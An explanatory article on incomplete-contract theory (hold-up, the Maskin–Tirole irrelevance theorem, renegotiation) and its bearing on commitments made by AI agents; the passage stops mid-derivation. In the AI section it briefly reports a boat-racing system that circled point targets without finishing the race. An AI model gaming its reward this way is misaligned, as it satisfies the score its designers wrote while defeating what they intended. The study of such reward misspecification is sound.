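# Incomplete Contracts and Unforeseen Contingencies: Lessons for Commitments by AI Agents

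## What is an incomplete contract?

An incomplete contract is one whose terms depend less fully on future events than its parties would like. Almost all real contracts are incomplete. A lease, a job offer or a twenty-year supply agreement covers some situations and leaves out others, often because nobody thought of them at the time. Lawyers have long known this, but until the 1980s economists' formal models dealt with contracts that covered everything. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), Oliver Hart recalled working with Sanford Grossman in the summer of 1983 on an old question, why one firm would ever buy another when it could simply sign a contract with it. They came to think that the answer lay in what contracts leave out. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), the main idea of Hart's work on incomplete contracts is that parties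 who cannot specify what to do in some future event must settle who will have the right to decide.

The same difficulty now arises for AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf with little supervision. An agent may commit to something and later face a situation it had never considered.

### Complete and incomplete contracts

*Economic Analysis of Contract Law* (Shavell, 2003) defines a contract as a specification of who must do what, when, and under which conditions. A *state of the world* is a full account of how everything relevant to the contract has turned out. A complete contract assigns an action to every state, so in mathematical terms it is a function from the set of states to the set of actions. Suppose a couple hire a photographer for their wedding and only two things can go wrong: the photographer may fall ill, and the couple may break off the engagement. There are then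 four possible states, and a complete contract specifies an action for each. Every further yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so twenty such facts give more than a million.

A contract that reads only "Photographer shall take wedding pictures on March 14" is incomplete because it lists no conditions. It still provides an instruction for every state, since by implication the photographer must show up even with appendicitis. Other contracts provide no instruction in some states. For example, if the couple's contract calls for video in the garden when it is sunny and still photographs indoors when it rains, it doesn't specify what to do when it is cloudy. Shavell uses the word *gap* only for cases like this.

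An instruction that covers every state can also be wrong in some of them. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement looks complete, but the parties presumably did not intend the farmer to owe peas after a hurricane destroyed the crop, or the buyer to owe $200 for rotten peas.

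Economists have never settled on one definition of an incomplete contract. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, complained that the literature had no clear definition, only ad hoc restrictions on the contracts that each model allows. For Shavell, a contract is incomplete if it omits any condition in the universe under consideration. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, calls a contract incomplete if it varies less with the state of the world than the parties might like. He conceded that this includes many contracts that economists do not normally call incomplete. His definition is loose, but it focuses on what the parties lose when a contract leaves something out.

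### Why contracts leave things out

Maskin lists three reasons why a contract may be incomplete. A court may be unable to establish some of the facts, the parties may be unable to foresee or describe some events in advance, and writing everything down may cost too much.

A clause could excuse the photographer in case of a stomach ache, but no judge could tell afterwards whether there was one, so a photographer who would rather be elsewhere that day could simply claim it. Economists call such a fact *unverifiable*, even if someone knows the truth. A fact is *observable* if the parties know it, and *verifiable* if whoever enforces the contract, usually a court, can also establish it. The photographer's effort at the wedding is observable, because the couple can watch it and the photographer knows it too. But Shavell explains that this shared knowledge is not enough to make a clause about effort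 workable, because either party can make false claims about it later. The parties can sometimes pay to make a fact verifiable. For example, a video of the photographer at work would turn some of what the couple saw into evidence.

Hart illustrates events that the parties cannot foresee or describe with the case of a power plant that locates next to a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can be impure in many ways. Ten years into the relationship, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper for the mine to produce but more expensive for the plant to burn, and the mine may be within its rights to deliver it.

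Tirole distinguishes "unforeseen" from "indescribable", two terms that often appear together, as they do in Maskin's list. In Tirole's example, a customer pays a research unit for an innovation. Neither side can describe the innovation in the contract, because the purpose of the research is to discover it. Yet both can foresee that the research may succeed, and they can put a value on success. The innovation is therefore *indescribable*, meaning that it can't be specified in advance, but not *unforeseen*, which would mean that a party had not conceived of it. The distinction matters because Maskin and Tirole proved an "irrelevance theorem": under stated conditions, indescribable states do not make the parties worse off if the parties can forecast their payoffs.

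The cost of writing is the most familiar of the three reasons. The couple and the photographer could add a clause about a car accident on the way to the wedding, which Shavell supposes might take them fifteen minutes. Under his rule, they leave the clause out if *p* × *l* is less than *c*, where *p* is the probability of the event, *l* is the loss they would jointly suffer from it without a clause, and *c* is the cost of including the clause. If the chance of an accident is one in a thousand and the loss would be $5,000, the clause is worth $5, and few people planning a wedding would spend fifteen minutes for that amount.

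Writing costs explain less than they seem to. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart point out in *More is Less* (2023) that few contracts in 2020 had clauses for a pandemic. Before the event, the low odds could explain the omission. Afterwards the odds no longer looked so low, and it seems the parties could have described a pandemic in verifiable terms, yet Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart knew of no evidence that firms were rushing to add such clauses. Their explanation is that a clause can do harm outside the case it covers, because each side may treat it as a benchmark when something else goes wrong and they have to bargain. Parties may also leave out a clause to avoid revealing what they know. Someone who proposes a low penalty for breach may lead the other side to suspect that a breach is likely, and so may prefer not to raise the matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield include several strategic motives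 of this sort in their list of reasons for incompleteness, which is much longer than Maskin's.

### Unlikely events and events nobody thought of

The wedding contract omits the car accident because the couple thought of it and judged it too improbable to include. Suppose instead that the owners of the power plant never thought of ash at all, so they gave it no probability, not even a low one. This is *unawareness*. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) illustrates it with a player who does not know that a board game has some crucial rule. A player who discovers the rule halfway through the game undergoes *awareness growth*.

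For contracts, being unaware of a possibility differs from giving it probability zero, although the two lead to the same behaviour in many models. Dekel et al. (1998) argue this from the choice between long and short contracts. An important advantage of a short contract is that the near future is easier to anticipate than the distant one. But a party that gave probability zero to everything it had failed to think of would expect no surprises, so it would see no value in this advantage. People who keep a contract short for this reason must suspect that they are missing something, even though they cannot name it.

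An unforeseen contingency may still have been foreseeable. *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole 2008) starts from the premise that thinking about contingencies takes time and effort, so the parties stop at some point and sign. They might have foreseen some of what later surprises them if they had been willing to think longer.

### The hold-up problem

The parties to an incomplete contract can often settle the missing terms later, but the damage happens earlier, when one of them decides whether to invest in the relationship.

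Suppose a seller can spend 6 to adapt a product to one buyer. The adaptation makes the product worth 10 more to that buyer but is useless to anyone else, so it would create a net gain of 4. However, the two have no enforceable price. They bargain after the seller has spent the 6, and they split the extra 10 equally. The seller gets 5, which leaves it 1 worse off than if it had not invested, while the buyer gets 5 for free. A seller who foresees this does not invest, and the two forgo the net gain of 4 that they could have shared.

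The seller's investment of 6 does not affect the bargaining because it is *sunk*, meaning that the seller cannot recover it by walking away. *Hold-up* means using a partner's sunk investment to extract better terms, and the prospect of it discourages investment. In general, if an investment costs *c* and adds *g* to the gains from trade, and the investor expects to keep a share *s* of those added gains, the investor profits only when *s* × *g* is larger than *c*. An equal split therefore rules out every investment that costs more than half of what it adds. Where the size of an investment can vary, as Hart and Moore (2007) explain in *Incomplete Contracts and Ownership*, investors usually invest too little because they bear the whole cost of each extra step and keep half the benefit.

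Shavell gives the example of a custom desk that costs $700 to make, is worth $1,000 to the buyer and has little or no value to anyone else. If the maker and buyer negotiate the price only after the desk exists, they might settle on $500. A maker who expects that won't build the desk, even though both would gain at a price of $800. They can avoid this problem by agreeing on $800 beforehand if a court will enforce the agreement. Shavell counts this among the main reasons people want courts to enforce contracts.

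A fixed price is not always enough, because a court may be unable to verify what the seller did. If a court could verify that the seller in the first example had adapted the product, the contract could require the buyer to pay 8 extra for the adapted version, and each side would be 2 better off. If only the parties can observe the adaptation, a simple fixed price has to be the same with or without it, so the seller does not adapt the product and saves the 6 it would cost.

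People can also fear hold-up without foreseeing what will cause it. The owners of Hart's power plant may not guess that ash will be the problem, but they can still expect that something will come up and that the mine will then be able to charge a high price to fix it. To protect themselves, they may build at an equal distance from several mines and pay more for transport, or they may buy the mine.

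People do not always behave as this reasoning predicts. In a laboratory experiment by the economists Hoppe and Schmitz, the buyer could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer after the seller decided whether to invest. Theory predicts that without a contract no seller will invest, but sellers did so in 22 of 53 pairs (41.5%). Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, gave a game with the same structure to AI agents running on the language models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Adapting a unit cost the seller 8 and raised its value to the buyer from 10 to 22. The buyer could observe the adaptation, but no court could verify it. Without a contract, no seller adapted in 288 games. When Yao and colleagues let the seller name the price, all 192 sellers adapted, asked for nearly the full value and got it. The human figure comes from a separate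 study with its own incentives, and the agents met only once, with no chance to talk or to earn a reputation. Even so, the reversal suggests that these agents were not reluctant to invest in general and that their choice depended on who would collect the gains.

### Commitments by AI agents

Researchers first linked incomplete contracts to AI by studying the relationship between a machine and its designer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward function, the formula that scores outcomes for a learning system, to a contract that the designer writes for the machine. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points without ever finishing the race. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison to language models, where a complete contract is infeasible because there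 are far too many pairs of input and output to specify the right reward for each. In these cases the designer fails to think of everything, but an AI agent can fail in the same way when it makes its own commitments.

Such a commitment can be an agreement with another party, much like a contract between people. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann et al., 2026), pairs of agents negotiated a catering contract in ordinary English and then carried it out over several weeks, while prices moved, food spoiled and deliveries went missing. Clauses for such contingencies could have improved the contracts, but the agents added them only when the researchers prompted them to. Because an agreement like this has two parties, they can change its terms if both consent, which is called *renegotiation*.

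An agent can also commit itself through a program that others can read beforehand. The best-known example is the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that moves money when set conditions hold. The other parties don't have to trust anyone to perform, because the program runs automatically. But this also means there is no judge who might excuse the pea farmer. If the code checks only whether the peas arrived by Tuesday, it treats a delay caused by a hurricane the same as one caused by laziness.

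The remaining kind of commitment doesn't require another party's agreement. The agent adopts a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation it may meet, and binds itself to follow it even when it would later prefer not to. The purpose is usually to influence others who can predict the agent. In the game of Chicken, for example, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel leaves the other driver no sensible choice but to swerve. An *updateless* agent takes this furthest by following the policy it judges best from its starting beliefs, even after learning more. A *revision* is a change the agent makes to such a policy without the other side's consent.

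Each of these is a rule for acting in different states of the world, and each can be incomplete in the ways that the wedding and the peas illustrate. Sajja and colleagues formally describe a contract as the set of policies that comply with it. The contract is incomplete if more than one policy complies, so that the parties still have to choose, or if an unanticipated state arises in which no policy can comply. A policy that an agent sets for itself can also fail in the second way. Macé and colleagues mention an agent that discovers a rule making its planned action impossible, which leaves it with no guidance. Cases are harder when the instruction is still clear but following it has become a bad idea.

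Should a promise still bind when something happens that its maker had not thought of? If it does, the farmer owes peas even after the hurricane. If surprise is enough to excuse breaking it, the buyer can reopen the agreed price after the seller has spent 6 relying on it, and a partner who would gain from backing out has a reason to arrange the surprise.

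## Do unforeseen events matter if payoffs can be forecast?

The farmer and the buyer of the peas would escape this dilemma if their contract could provide for a surprise without naming it. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, proved with their irrelevance theorem that rational parties can often write such a contract. The parties need to know only how much they might gain or lose and with what probabilities, not which events might occur.

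### A tension in the standard models

Economists usually justify incomplete contracts by saying that people cannot foresee or describe everything that may matter. Yet in their models, the parties choose contracts and investments by working backwards from the payoffs they expect, a method called dynamic programming. Maskin and Tirole saw a tension between these two assumptions. The owners of the power plant in Hart's example choose a location with hold-up in mind, although they don't know what will cause it. To do so, they must have some idea of how much they might lose and how likely each loss is. Even if they never thought of ash, they have considered a loss as large as the one it causes.

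Tirole concluded that for rational parties contingencies are never unforeseen, but "at worst" indescribable. His example shows how a customer can pay a research unit for an innovation without the contract describing it. Suppose a successful innovation will be worth 100 to the customer and anything else will be worth nothing. They sign a contract under which the research unit will later describe a technique, and the customer will either take it and pay 50 or refuse it and pay nothing. The contract forbids any other deal between them. If the research succeeds, the customer accepts because it gains 50. If the research fails and the unit describes something useless, the customer refuses. The unit therefore earns 50 when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, as it would under a contract that described the innovation.

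This contract can be so simple because the parties know beforehand what a success is worth. If the value could be either 100 or 30, a customer facing a fixed price of 50 would refuse an innovation worth 30, even though both sides would gain from a sale at 20. The parties would do better with terms that depend on the value.

### Contracts written in numbers

A *number-based contract* has such terms. The parties cannot name their future options, so they number them and write down what each might be worth. Suppose the power plant and the mine expect that in ten years there will be two ways to supply the coal. They don't know what these will be, but they forecast that one of two sets of payoffs will apply:

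| Forecast | Option 1 | Option 2 | Contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | worth 10 to the plant, costs the mine 3 | worth 4, costs 1 | option 1 at a price of 7 |
| B | worth 6 to the plant, costs the mine 5 | worth 5, costs 2 | option 2 at a price of 3 |

In each case the contract selects the option with the larger joint gain. Ten years later the parties discover that option 1 means low-ash coal and option 2 means high-ash coal, although the word "ash" does not appear in the contract. Maskin and Tirole call the match between option numbers and physical actions a *deciphering key*.

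In their notation, each party has its own function *v*(*k*, *y*), which gives its payoff from option number *k* together with an amount of money *y*. The contract assigns an option and a payment to every pair of functions that the parties think possible. They can write the contract in advance because it contains only numbers. Maskin and Tirole compare the idea to economist Kenneth Arrow's result that people can first trade securities that pay money, then buy goods once they know what has happened. Under the right conditions, they end up with the same goods as if they had traded every good for every contingency at the start.

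But a court cannot verify which forecast came true or which number belongs to which kind of coal. Suppose forecast B is true. If the mine tells the truth, it earns 1 by supplying option 2. If it successfully claims that forecast A is true, it supplies option 1 for 7 and earns 2, while the plant pays 7 for something worth 6. So the contract also has to give the parties a reason to be honest. It does this through a *mechanism*, a set procedure of announcements, challenges and payments that determines the outcome once the state is known. The rules of the mechanism cannot refer to the options' physical properties, since nobody knows them when the contract is signed. For example, the contract can include the rule "carry out the action that the mine proposes" but not "deliver the purer coal".

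### How a challenge exposes a false claim

Maskin later gave a simpler version of the mechanism, adapted from a 1988 design by the economists John Moore and Rafael Repullo. A seller will make one unit of a good for a buyer. First, the seller does research that makes the good more valuable to the buyer, and the buyer develops an input that lowers the seller's production cost. By the time they trade, both know the good's value to the buyer and its cost to the seller, but a court can verify neither.

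The buyer announces the value and the seller announces the cost. If nobody objects, they trade at a price that rises one for one with both announcements. Suppose the true value is 10, the true cost is 3, and the price is the announced value plus the announced cost minus 6. Honest announcements then lead to a price of 7. To pay less, the buyer announces a value of 6, which would lower the price to 3.

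The seller knows that this is false and can challenge it. To do so, the seller offers the buyer a choice between "no trade, pay 0" and "trade, pay 8". The buyer's gain from each option depends on what the good is really worth:

| | No trade, pay 0 | Trade, pay 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer who values the good at 6 | 0 | −2 |
| Buyer who values the good at 10 | 0 | 2 |

A buyer whose value really was 6 would choose not to trade at 8. This buyer prefers to trade, which reveals that the announcement was false. The seller could have used any price between 6 and 10, and knows this range because both parties know the true value.

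The buyer can test the seller in the same way. Suppose the seller's cost is 3, but the seller announces 5 to raise the price. The buyer offers a choice between "no trade, receive 0" and "produce the good, receive 4". A seller with a cost of 5 would refuse to produce for 4, but one with a cost of 3 accepts and makes a profit of 1.

Fines give each side a reason to use these tests, and to use them honestly. Suppose the buyer must pay the seller a fine of 20 as soon as the seller challenges a claim. If the challenge succeeds, the buyer also trades at 8 and ends up with 10 − 8 − 20 = −18, instead of the 3 it would have gained by telling the truth. The seller gets 20 + 8 − 3 = 25, but would have gained nothing by letting the false claim pass, since a price of 3 would only have covered its cost. The seller will therefore challenge a false claim, and a buyer who expects this won't make one.

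A challenge to a true claim fails. If the buyer's value is 10, as announced, the buyer will choose between any two options the seller offers as a buyer with that value would. The buyer therefore takes the option designed for an honest buyer, and the seller must pay 40, twice the fine. The seller loses 20 on the fines and cannot recover this through the price. As long as one of the options is to walk away for nothing, the buyer will never pay more than 10, which is only 3 above the honest price.

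The 40 has to go to someone outside the contract. If it went to the buyer, a dishonest buyer could choose "no trade", pay 20 and collect 40. But paying an outsider gives the two parties a reason to strike a new deal at the last moment and share the money. Maskin addresses this problem by assuming that both dislike risk.

If everyone reasons correctly, no one makes these payments. Both parties announce the truth, neither challenges, and they trade at 7. The challenges and fines matter only because the parties know what would happen if one of them lied.

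### Why both sides invest

The price formula also solves the hold-up problem. Let *v* be the value of the good, *c* the cost of producing it and *k* a constant, which is −6 in the example. The price is *v* + *c* + *k*. If the seller has spent *e*₁ on research and the buyer has spent *e*₂ on the input, their payoffs are:

- seller: (*v* + *c* + *k*) − *c* − *e*₁ = *v* + *k* − *e*₁
- buyer: *v* − (*v* + *c* + *k*) − *e*₂ = −*c* − *k* − *e*₂

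The cost *c* drops out of the seller's payoff, leaving the value of the good minus the cost of the research, plus a constant. The seller therefore chooses the amount of research that maximizes *v* − *e*₁. The value *v* drops out of the buyer's payoff, so the buyer chooses the spending that minimizes *c* + *e*₂. Both choices are also best for the two parties together.

In the earlier hold-up example, an investment of 6 would have added 10 in value, but the seller would have kept only 5 of it. Under Maskin's formula, the price would rise by the full 10, leaving the seller a profit of 4. If the buyer spends 1 to lower the seller's cost by 3, the price falls by 3 and the buyer gains 2. Both sides can receive the full return on their own investments because neither receives any of the return on the other's.

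The constant *k* determines how the buyer and seller split the total gain. If the seller has spent 2 and the buyer 1, the total gain is 10 − 3 − 2 − 1 = 4, and *k* = −6 gives each of them 2. With *k* = −7, the seller would get 1 and the buyer 3. They can choose *k* at the start without affecting either party's incentive to invest.

If the parties could describe the good and the input in advance, an ordinary contract could achieve the same result by listing the required characteristics and setting a penalty for missing them. Maskin's mechanism leads to the same investments even though the contract does not describe the product. He assumes that a court can tell afterward whether the seller has delivered the right good. If it could not, the parties could add another round of announcements and challenges about the good's characteristics.

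### The theorem and its conditions

Maskin and Tirole designed their mechanism for cases with many possible actions. Once the state is known, one party announces every action the two could take, both parties' payoffs from each, and the deciphering key. The other party can challenge the list of actions by naming a feasible action it omits or an infeasible one it includes. It can challenge the payoffs by offering a choice like the one between "no trade" and "trade, pay 8". If it accepts everything, the formula in the contract determines what they do and who pays.

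Listing every feasible action could be a huge task, so they added a shortcut. One party can first propose a single action and a payment. The other can accept, or pay a small fee to start the full procedure. Both know what outcome the full procedure would produce, so the first party proposes almost exactly that outcome and the other accepts. The parties therefore describe only one action, and they do so when they can see what it is.

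Theorem 1 is the general result. Even when the parties cannot describe the possible states, there is a mechanism that gives both of them the same payoffs as the complete contract they would have written if they could, provided that they play a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each party does what is best for itself at every step, given what will follow, including at steps the parties never expect to reach.

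The result depends on several conditions. After the event, both parties must know both sides' payoffs, because otherwise neither could recognise a false claim. A court must be able to verify whether a given action is feasible. The parties must be unable to renegotiate, since a fine won't deter them if they expect to bargain it away. They need a fallback they can describe in advance, such as not trading, and both must like it less than what the contract gives them. Neither party can already be paying the most it is able to under the contract, because that would leave no room for a penalty. The contract must be *Pareto-optimal*, meaning no alternative would make one party better off without hurting the other. It must also be *welfare-neutral*.

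Welfare-neutrality concerns states that differ physically but leave the parties with the same preferences. In one state the best part for a machine might be a steel valve, and in another a ceramic valve with the same value and the same cost. Maskin and Tirole call two states equivalent if the actions in one can be paired with the actions in the other so that, for each party,

*u*(*x*, *y*) = *a* × *u*′(*x*′, *y*) + *b*.

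Here *u* is the party's utility in the first state and *u*′ its utility in the second, *x* and *x*′ are paired actions, *y* is money, and *a* is positive. The numbers *a* and *b* may differ between the parties, but they only change the scale of utility and don't affect anyone's choices, even among gambles. A contract is welfare-neutral if it gives each party the same utility in equivalent states, after this change of scale.

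The theorem needs this condition because a mechanism distinguishes states through the parties' choices. In equivalent states the parties have the same options and the same preferences, so they will choose the same way in both.

Theorem 2 identifies cases where the condition leaves the parties no worse off. Suppose that two equivalent states are equally likely, and that a complete contract gives the seller a utility of 8 in the first and 4 in the second. The parties can instead sign a contract to toss a coin between the two outcomes in either state. The seller's expected utility is 6 under both contracts, but the new one treats the two states alike. If the states aren't equally likely, the parties can adjust the odds of the coin.

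This replacement works under two assumptions. First, the parties' investments must not affect the relative likelihood of the two states, or the coin toss could remove a reason to invest. Second, the value of an extra dollar to one party relative to the other must be the same in both states, or the parties could gain by moving money from one state to the other. Maskin and Tirole found that virtually all the incomplete-contract models they knew of satisfied both assumptions. In those models, the parties' inability to describe the future did them no harm, so it could not be the reason their contracts were incomplete.

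### When description does matter

The first assumption fails in an example about the colour of a widget. A risk-averse worker makes a widget for a customer and can either work hard or shirk. Hard work makes high quality more likely but does not guarantee it. Nobody cares about the widget's colour, but it is always blue if the worker works hard and red if the worker shirks.

If the parties can foresee the colours, the contract can require the customer to pay if the widget is blue. A worker who works hard is then certain to be paid. If they cannot foresee the colours, the payment has to depend on quality, which exposes the worker to luck. Suppose hard work lowers the worker's utility by 4 and raises the chance of high quality from 40% to 80%. To make hard work worthwhile, a bonus for high quality must add at least 10 to the worker's utility, because hard work makes the bonus only 40 percentage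 points more likely. A worker who works hard still misses the bonus one time in five.

Both parties can see the finished widget's colour, but a mechanism cannot use their choices to establish it. The challenge to the buyer worked because buyers with values of 10 and 6 choose differently when offered a trade at 8. A worker who has made a red widget has the same preferences from then on as one who has made a blue widget of the same quality, so their choices cannot reveal the colour. The colour is useful only if the contract names it in advance and a court can look at it.

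Maskin and Tirole also give an example in which the lack of a description removes the incentive to work altogether. After the worker has worked or shirked, the parties must carry out one of two actions. The actions are physically different in the two cases, but they correspond to each other as the columns of this table show. Each cell gives the employer's payoff, followed by the worker's payoff after subtracting the cost of effort:

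| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker has worked | 3, 1 | 5, 4 |
| Worker has shirked | 0, 2 | 2, 5 |

A contract that can describe the actions calls for action 2 after work and action 1 after shirking. The worker then gets 4 from working and 2 from shirking, so the worker works and the employer gets 5. A contract that can't describe the actions can't achieve this. Whether the worker works or shirks, action 2 gives the employer 2 more than action 1 and the worker 3 more, so no mechanism can distinguish the two cases and the parties must do the same thing in both. The worker is then always 1 better off by shirking. The best they can achieve is 2 for the employer and 5 for the worker, a joint payoff of 7 instead of 9.

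The other assumption fails when the parties want insurance. Tirole considers someone with a risky income whose attitude to risk is the same whether that income turns out high or low. For example, a grower might earn 40 in a bad year and 100 in a good one, with equal chances. An insurer could pay the grower 30 in bad years and collect 30 in good years, leaving the grower with 70 every year. This insurance is easy to write if the contract can name the blight that causes bad years and a court can confirm that it struck. If nobody can describe the cause in advance and the grower's income is hidden, the grower will claim a bad year every time. The insurer cannot expose the false claim by offering a choice, because this grower would choose the same way after a good year as after a bad one, so the grower gets no insurance.

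The theorem also does not cover one of the most common models in economics, in which an employer rewards a worker whose effort nobody can observe. A contract in this model typically ties pay to profit. Once the profit has come in, it no longer affects any remaining decision, so the parties cannot use a mechanism to reveal it and must describe it in the contract. The research unit's customer, by contrast, still has to decide whether to take the technique, and that decision reveals whether the technique is useful.

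Tirole treats all such cases as a loss of information. When nobody can describe the states, the grower is in the same position as someone who can list the possible events but doesn't know which of them go with a low income. Economists already had tools for studying how poorer information harms the parties to a contract, so in his view they didn't need a new kind of theory for states that can't be described.

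### Unverifiable facts and writing costs

The irrelevance theorem compares parties who can describe the future with parties who cannot. Both may suffer from other problems, so the theorem does not imply that the parties achieve an ideal result. Maskin stresses that a court's inability to verify facts may still do harm.

Adding numbers for effort to the research contract shows the difference. Suppose the unit can choose its probability of success *e* at a cost to itself of 100 × *e*², and a success is still worth 100. The parties' joint gain is highest at a 50% chance of success, which yields an expected 50 at a cost of 25. But the customer cannot observe effort, and the unit has no money to buy the right to the whole reward. If the customer promises a reward *y*, the unit chooses *e* = *y*/200. The customer's expected profit, *e* × (100 − *y*), is then highest at a reward of 50. At that reward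 the unit succeeds only 25% of the time, and the joint gain is 18.75 instead of 25. The parties lose this 6.25 because effort is hidden, whether or not they can describe the innovation. The contract under which the customer may take the technique or leave it prevents any further loss but does not recover the 6.25.

Shavell rejected a clause about the wedding photographer's effort because of the risk of false claims. Maskin's buyer could also make false claims, but the mechanism exposes them. Tirole explains that a mechanism can reveal a fact both parties know if it still affects what they want to do next, as the buyer's value does before the trade. By contrast, the photographer's effort no longer affects any choice once the wedding is over, and neither do unmeasured services that an employee provided years ago. Economists had often assumed that no contract could use a fact they called "observable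 but not verifiable." On Tirole's account, they need to show in each case why no mechanism could make the parties reveal it.

A fact that a court can verify may still be of no use to the parties if they could not describe it in advance. *Undescribable Contingencies* treats description and verification as separate requirements. The parties must describe precisely in advance what they want in each case, and the court must be able to verify afterwards which case has occurred. Maskin and Tirole's result removes the need for description only where the parties' own choices can replace it.

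The theorem also leaves aside the cost of writing a contract. Maskin accepted this cost as a valid reason for leaving terms out, but saw no widely accepted way to measure it. According to AEI's *Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract*, the economists Corrao, Flynn and Sastry have since shown that even tiny costs of drafting and of foreseeing contingencies make an incomplete contract best, however much is at stake, but that the cost of proving a breach afterwards never has this effect.

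### What economists made of it

Maskin and Tirole's mechanism looks like no ordinary business contract, and they expected readers to dismiss it as hopelessly unrealistic. They thought this would miss its purpose, which was to find out what rational parties could achieve, not to recommend a way of doing business. Maskin added that familiar institutions such as auctions and options use much the same logic. For example, someone who exercises an option to buy a good at 8 reveals that it is worth at least 8 to them. Maskin also thought that economists should ask why nobody has introduced something better if the institutions people use do worse than his mechanism.

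Maskin and Tirole thought it more reasonable to look for a theory of people who are less than fully rational, though they admitted that economics had made little progress towards one. Maskin doubted that real people can forecast their payoffs as well as the theorem requires.

Tirole thought that the irrelevance of description might be "more a challenge to modeling than a descriptive phenomenon". He thought describing events in advance has some use in practice, but he objected to economists using indescribable events to explain, say, why a firm buys its supplier, while assuming that both firms calculate their payoffs perfectly. Since economists had no good theory of limited rationality, he thought it acceptable for them to study simple contracts without explaining why the contracts are simple, as long as they remembered the risk in doing so. Whatever makes real contracts simple might also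 change how the parties behave in other ways, and a model that assumes simplicity would miss this.

Tirole suggested another reason why ownership, authority and patents are so common. They may still work tolerably well when people misjudge a situation or make mistakes, and someone who has learned how they work in one setting can use them in another. A mechanism with large fines and several rounds of challenges may have neither advantage. He offered this as a conjecture, because economists had little understanding of how to model such robustness.

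Hart and Moore (1999) answered the criticism in the same issue of the journal, in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*. Their model gives a rigorous reason for contracts to be incomplete, but only if the parties cannot commit to not renegotiating. Hart kept looking for better foundations for years. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *An Intellectual Contract Honored*, the finance professor Luigi Zingales recalls that Hart, at the age of 60, "had the intellectual courage to admit defeat" and accepted Maskin and Tirole's criticisms.

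## What changes when the parties can renegotiate?

Maskin and Tirole proved their main theorem for parties who cannot renegotiate, while Hart and Moore's reply assumes that they can. Parties who expect to change a contract later may ignore the threats meant to keep them honest, or may invest less in the first place. This can happen even though nobody has to agree to a change that would make them worse off.

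### How the parties bargain away a fine

In Maskin's mechanism of announcements and challenges, the good is worth 10 to the buyer and costs the seller 3, and honest parties trade at 7. Suppose the buyer announces a value of 6, and the seller challenges and collects the fine of 20 from the buyer. The buyer then has two options. Choosing "trade, pay 8" admits the lie and leaves the buyer with −18. Choosing "no trade" makes the challenge fail, and the seller owes 40 to an outsider.

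Without renegotiation the buyer admits the lie, since −18 is better than −20. But if the buyer chooses "no trade", neither side wants the outsider to have the 40. They can cancel the contract and share the money, with the seller giving the buyer 20. They also gain by trading the good after all, which brings each of them half of 10 − 3, or 3.5. The buyer ends up with −20 + 20 + 3.5 = 3.5, which is more than the 3 the buyer would have got by being honest. The seller also gets 3.5. They would have reached the same payoffs with no contract, so each again keeps only half the return on an investment.

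Paying the 40 to the buyer would not help, since it would reward the lie directly. In Maskin's view, it is generally hard to punish one party without rewarding the other when they can renegotiate.

### From one known good to many possible goods

Hart and Moore studied renegotiation in a 1988 article. According to Serrano (2004), Maskin and Moore followed it with the first general study of how renegotiation limits what mechanisms can do. In the 1988 model, a buyer and a seller know which good they will trade, but its value and cost depend partly on luck. Suppose they fix a price of 5, and the good turns out to be worth 9 to the buyer and to cost the seller 6. The seller refuses to deliver at 5, and a court cannot tell which side blocked the trade, so the buyer raises the price to 6. If the seller had invested more and brought the cost down to 5.50, the buyer would have needed to offer only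 5.50 and would have kept the saving.

Economists soon found contracts that avoid this outcome in some settings. Evans (2005), in *Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments*, describes two, one based on options to trade and the other on terms that shape the later bargaining. Both rest on the assumptions that the parties know from the start which good they should trade and that neither side's investment directly benefits the other.

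The economist Ilya Segal dropped the first assumption in 1999. In his model, one of *n* possible goods will turn out to be the right one, and the parties learn which only after they have invested. Every wrong good gives one of them a way to hold up the other. Suppose the right good is worth 7 to the buyer and costs the seller 1. A gold-plated version is worth 11 and costs 9, and a cheap imitation is worth nothing and costs nothing. If the contract calls for a wrong good, the parties will switch to the right one and split the gain from switching equally. At a price of 4, their payoffs are:

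| Good the contract calls for | Buyer and seller before renegotiation | Buyer and seller after renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Right good | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Gold-plated good | 7, −5 | 9, −3 |
| Cheap imitation | −4, 4 | −1, 7 |

A buyer with the right to choose would demand the gold-plated good in order to be paid for giving it up, while a seller with that right would threaten to deliver the imitation.

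With only two goods, a contract can still prevent this. Suppose one is the right good and the other is gold-plated, but the parties don't yet know which is which. They agree that each will later name the right good. If they name the same one, they trade it at 4. If they disagree, the seller supplies the good the seller named, and the buyer pays 4 plus a penalty of 5.

A buyer who falsely names the gold-plated good then pays 9 for the right one and loses 2. A seller who falsely names it has to supply it for 9, which only covers its cost. After renegotiation the seller gets 2, one less than by telling the truth. So both name the right good. The price stays at 4, so the seller keeps all of any further cost savings.

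The same rule fails if the wrong good is a cheap imitation. The seller could name the imitation, collect 9 for something that costs nothing, and end up with 12 after renegotiation. In that case the contract should require the good the buyer named and charge the seller a small penalty, such as 3. The rule that deters one kind of false claim rewards another, and more false claims become possible as the number of goods grows.

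A little algebra shows why no cleverer contract can cope when there are many goods. Suppose the contract calls for a good worth *v* and costing *c* at a price *p*, and the right good would yield a gain of *W*. After renegotiation the seller has

*p* − *c* + ½[*W* − (*v* − *c*)] = *p* + ½*W* − ½(*v* + *c*).

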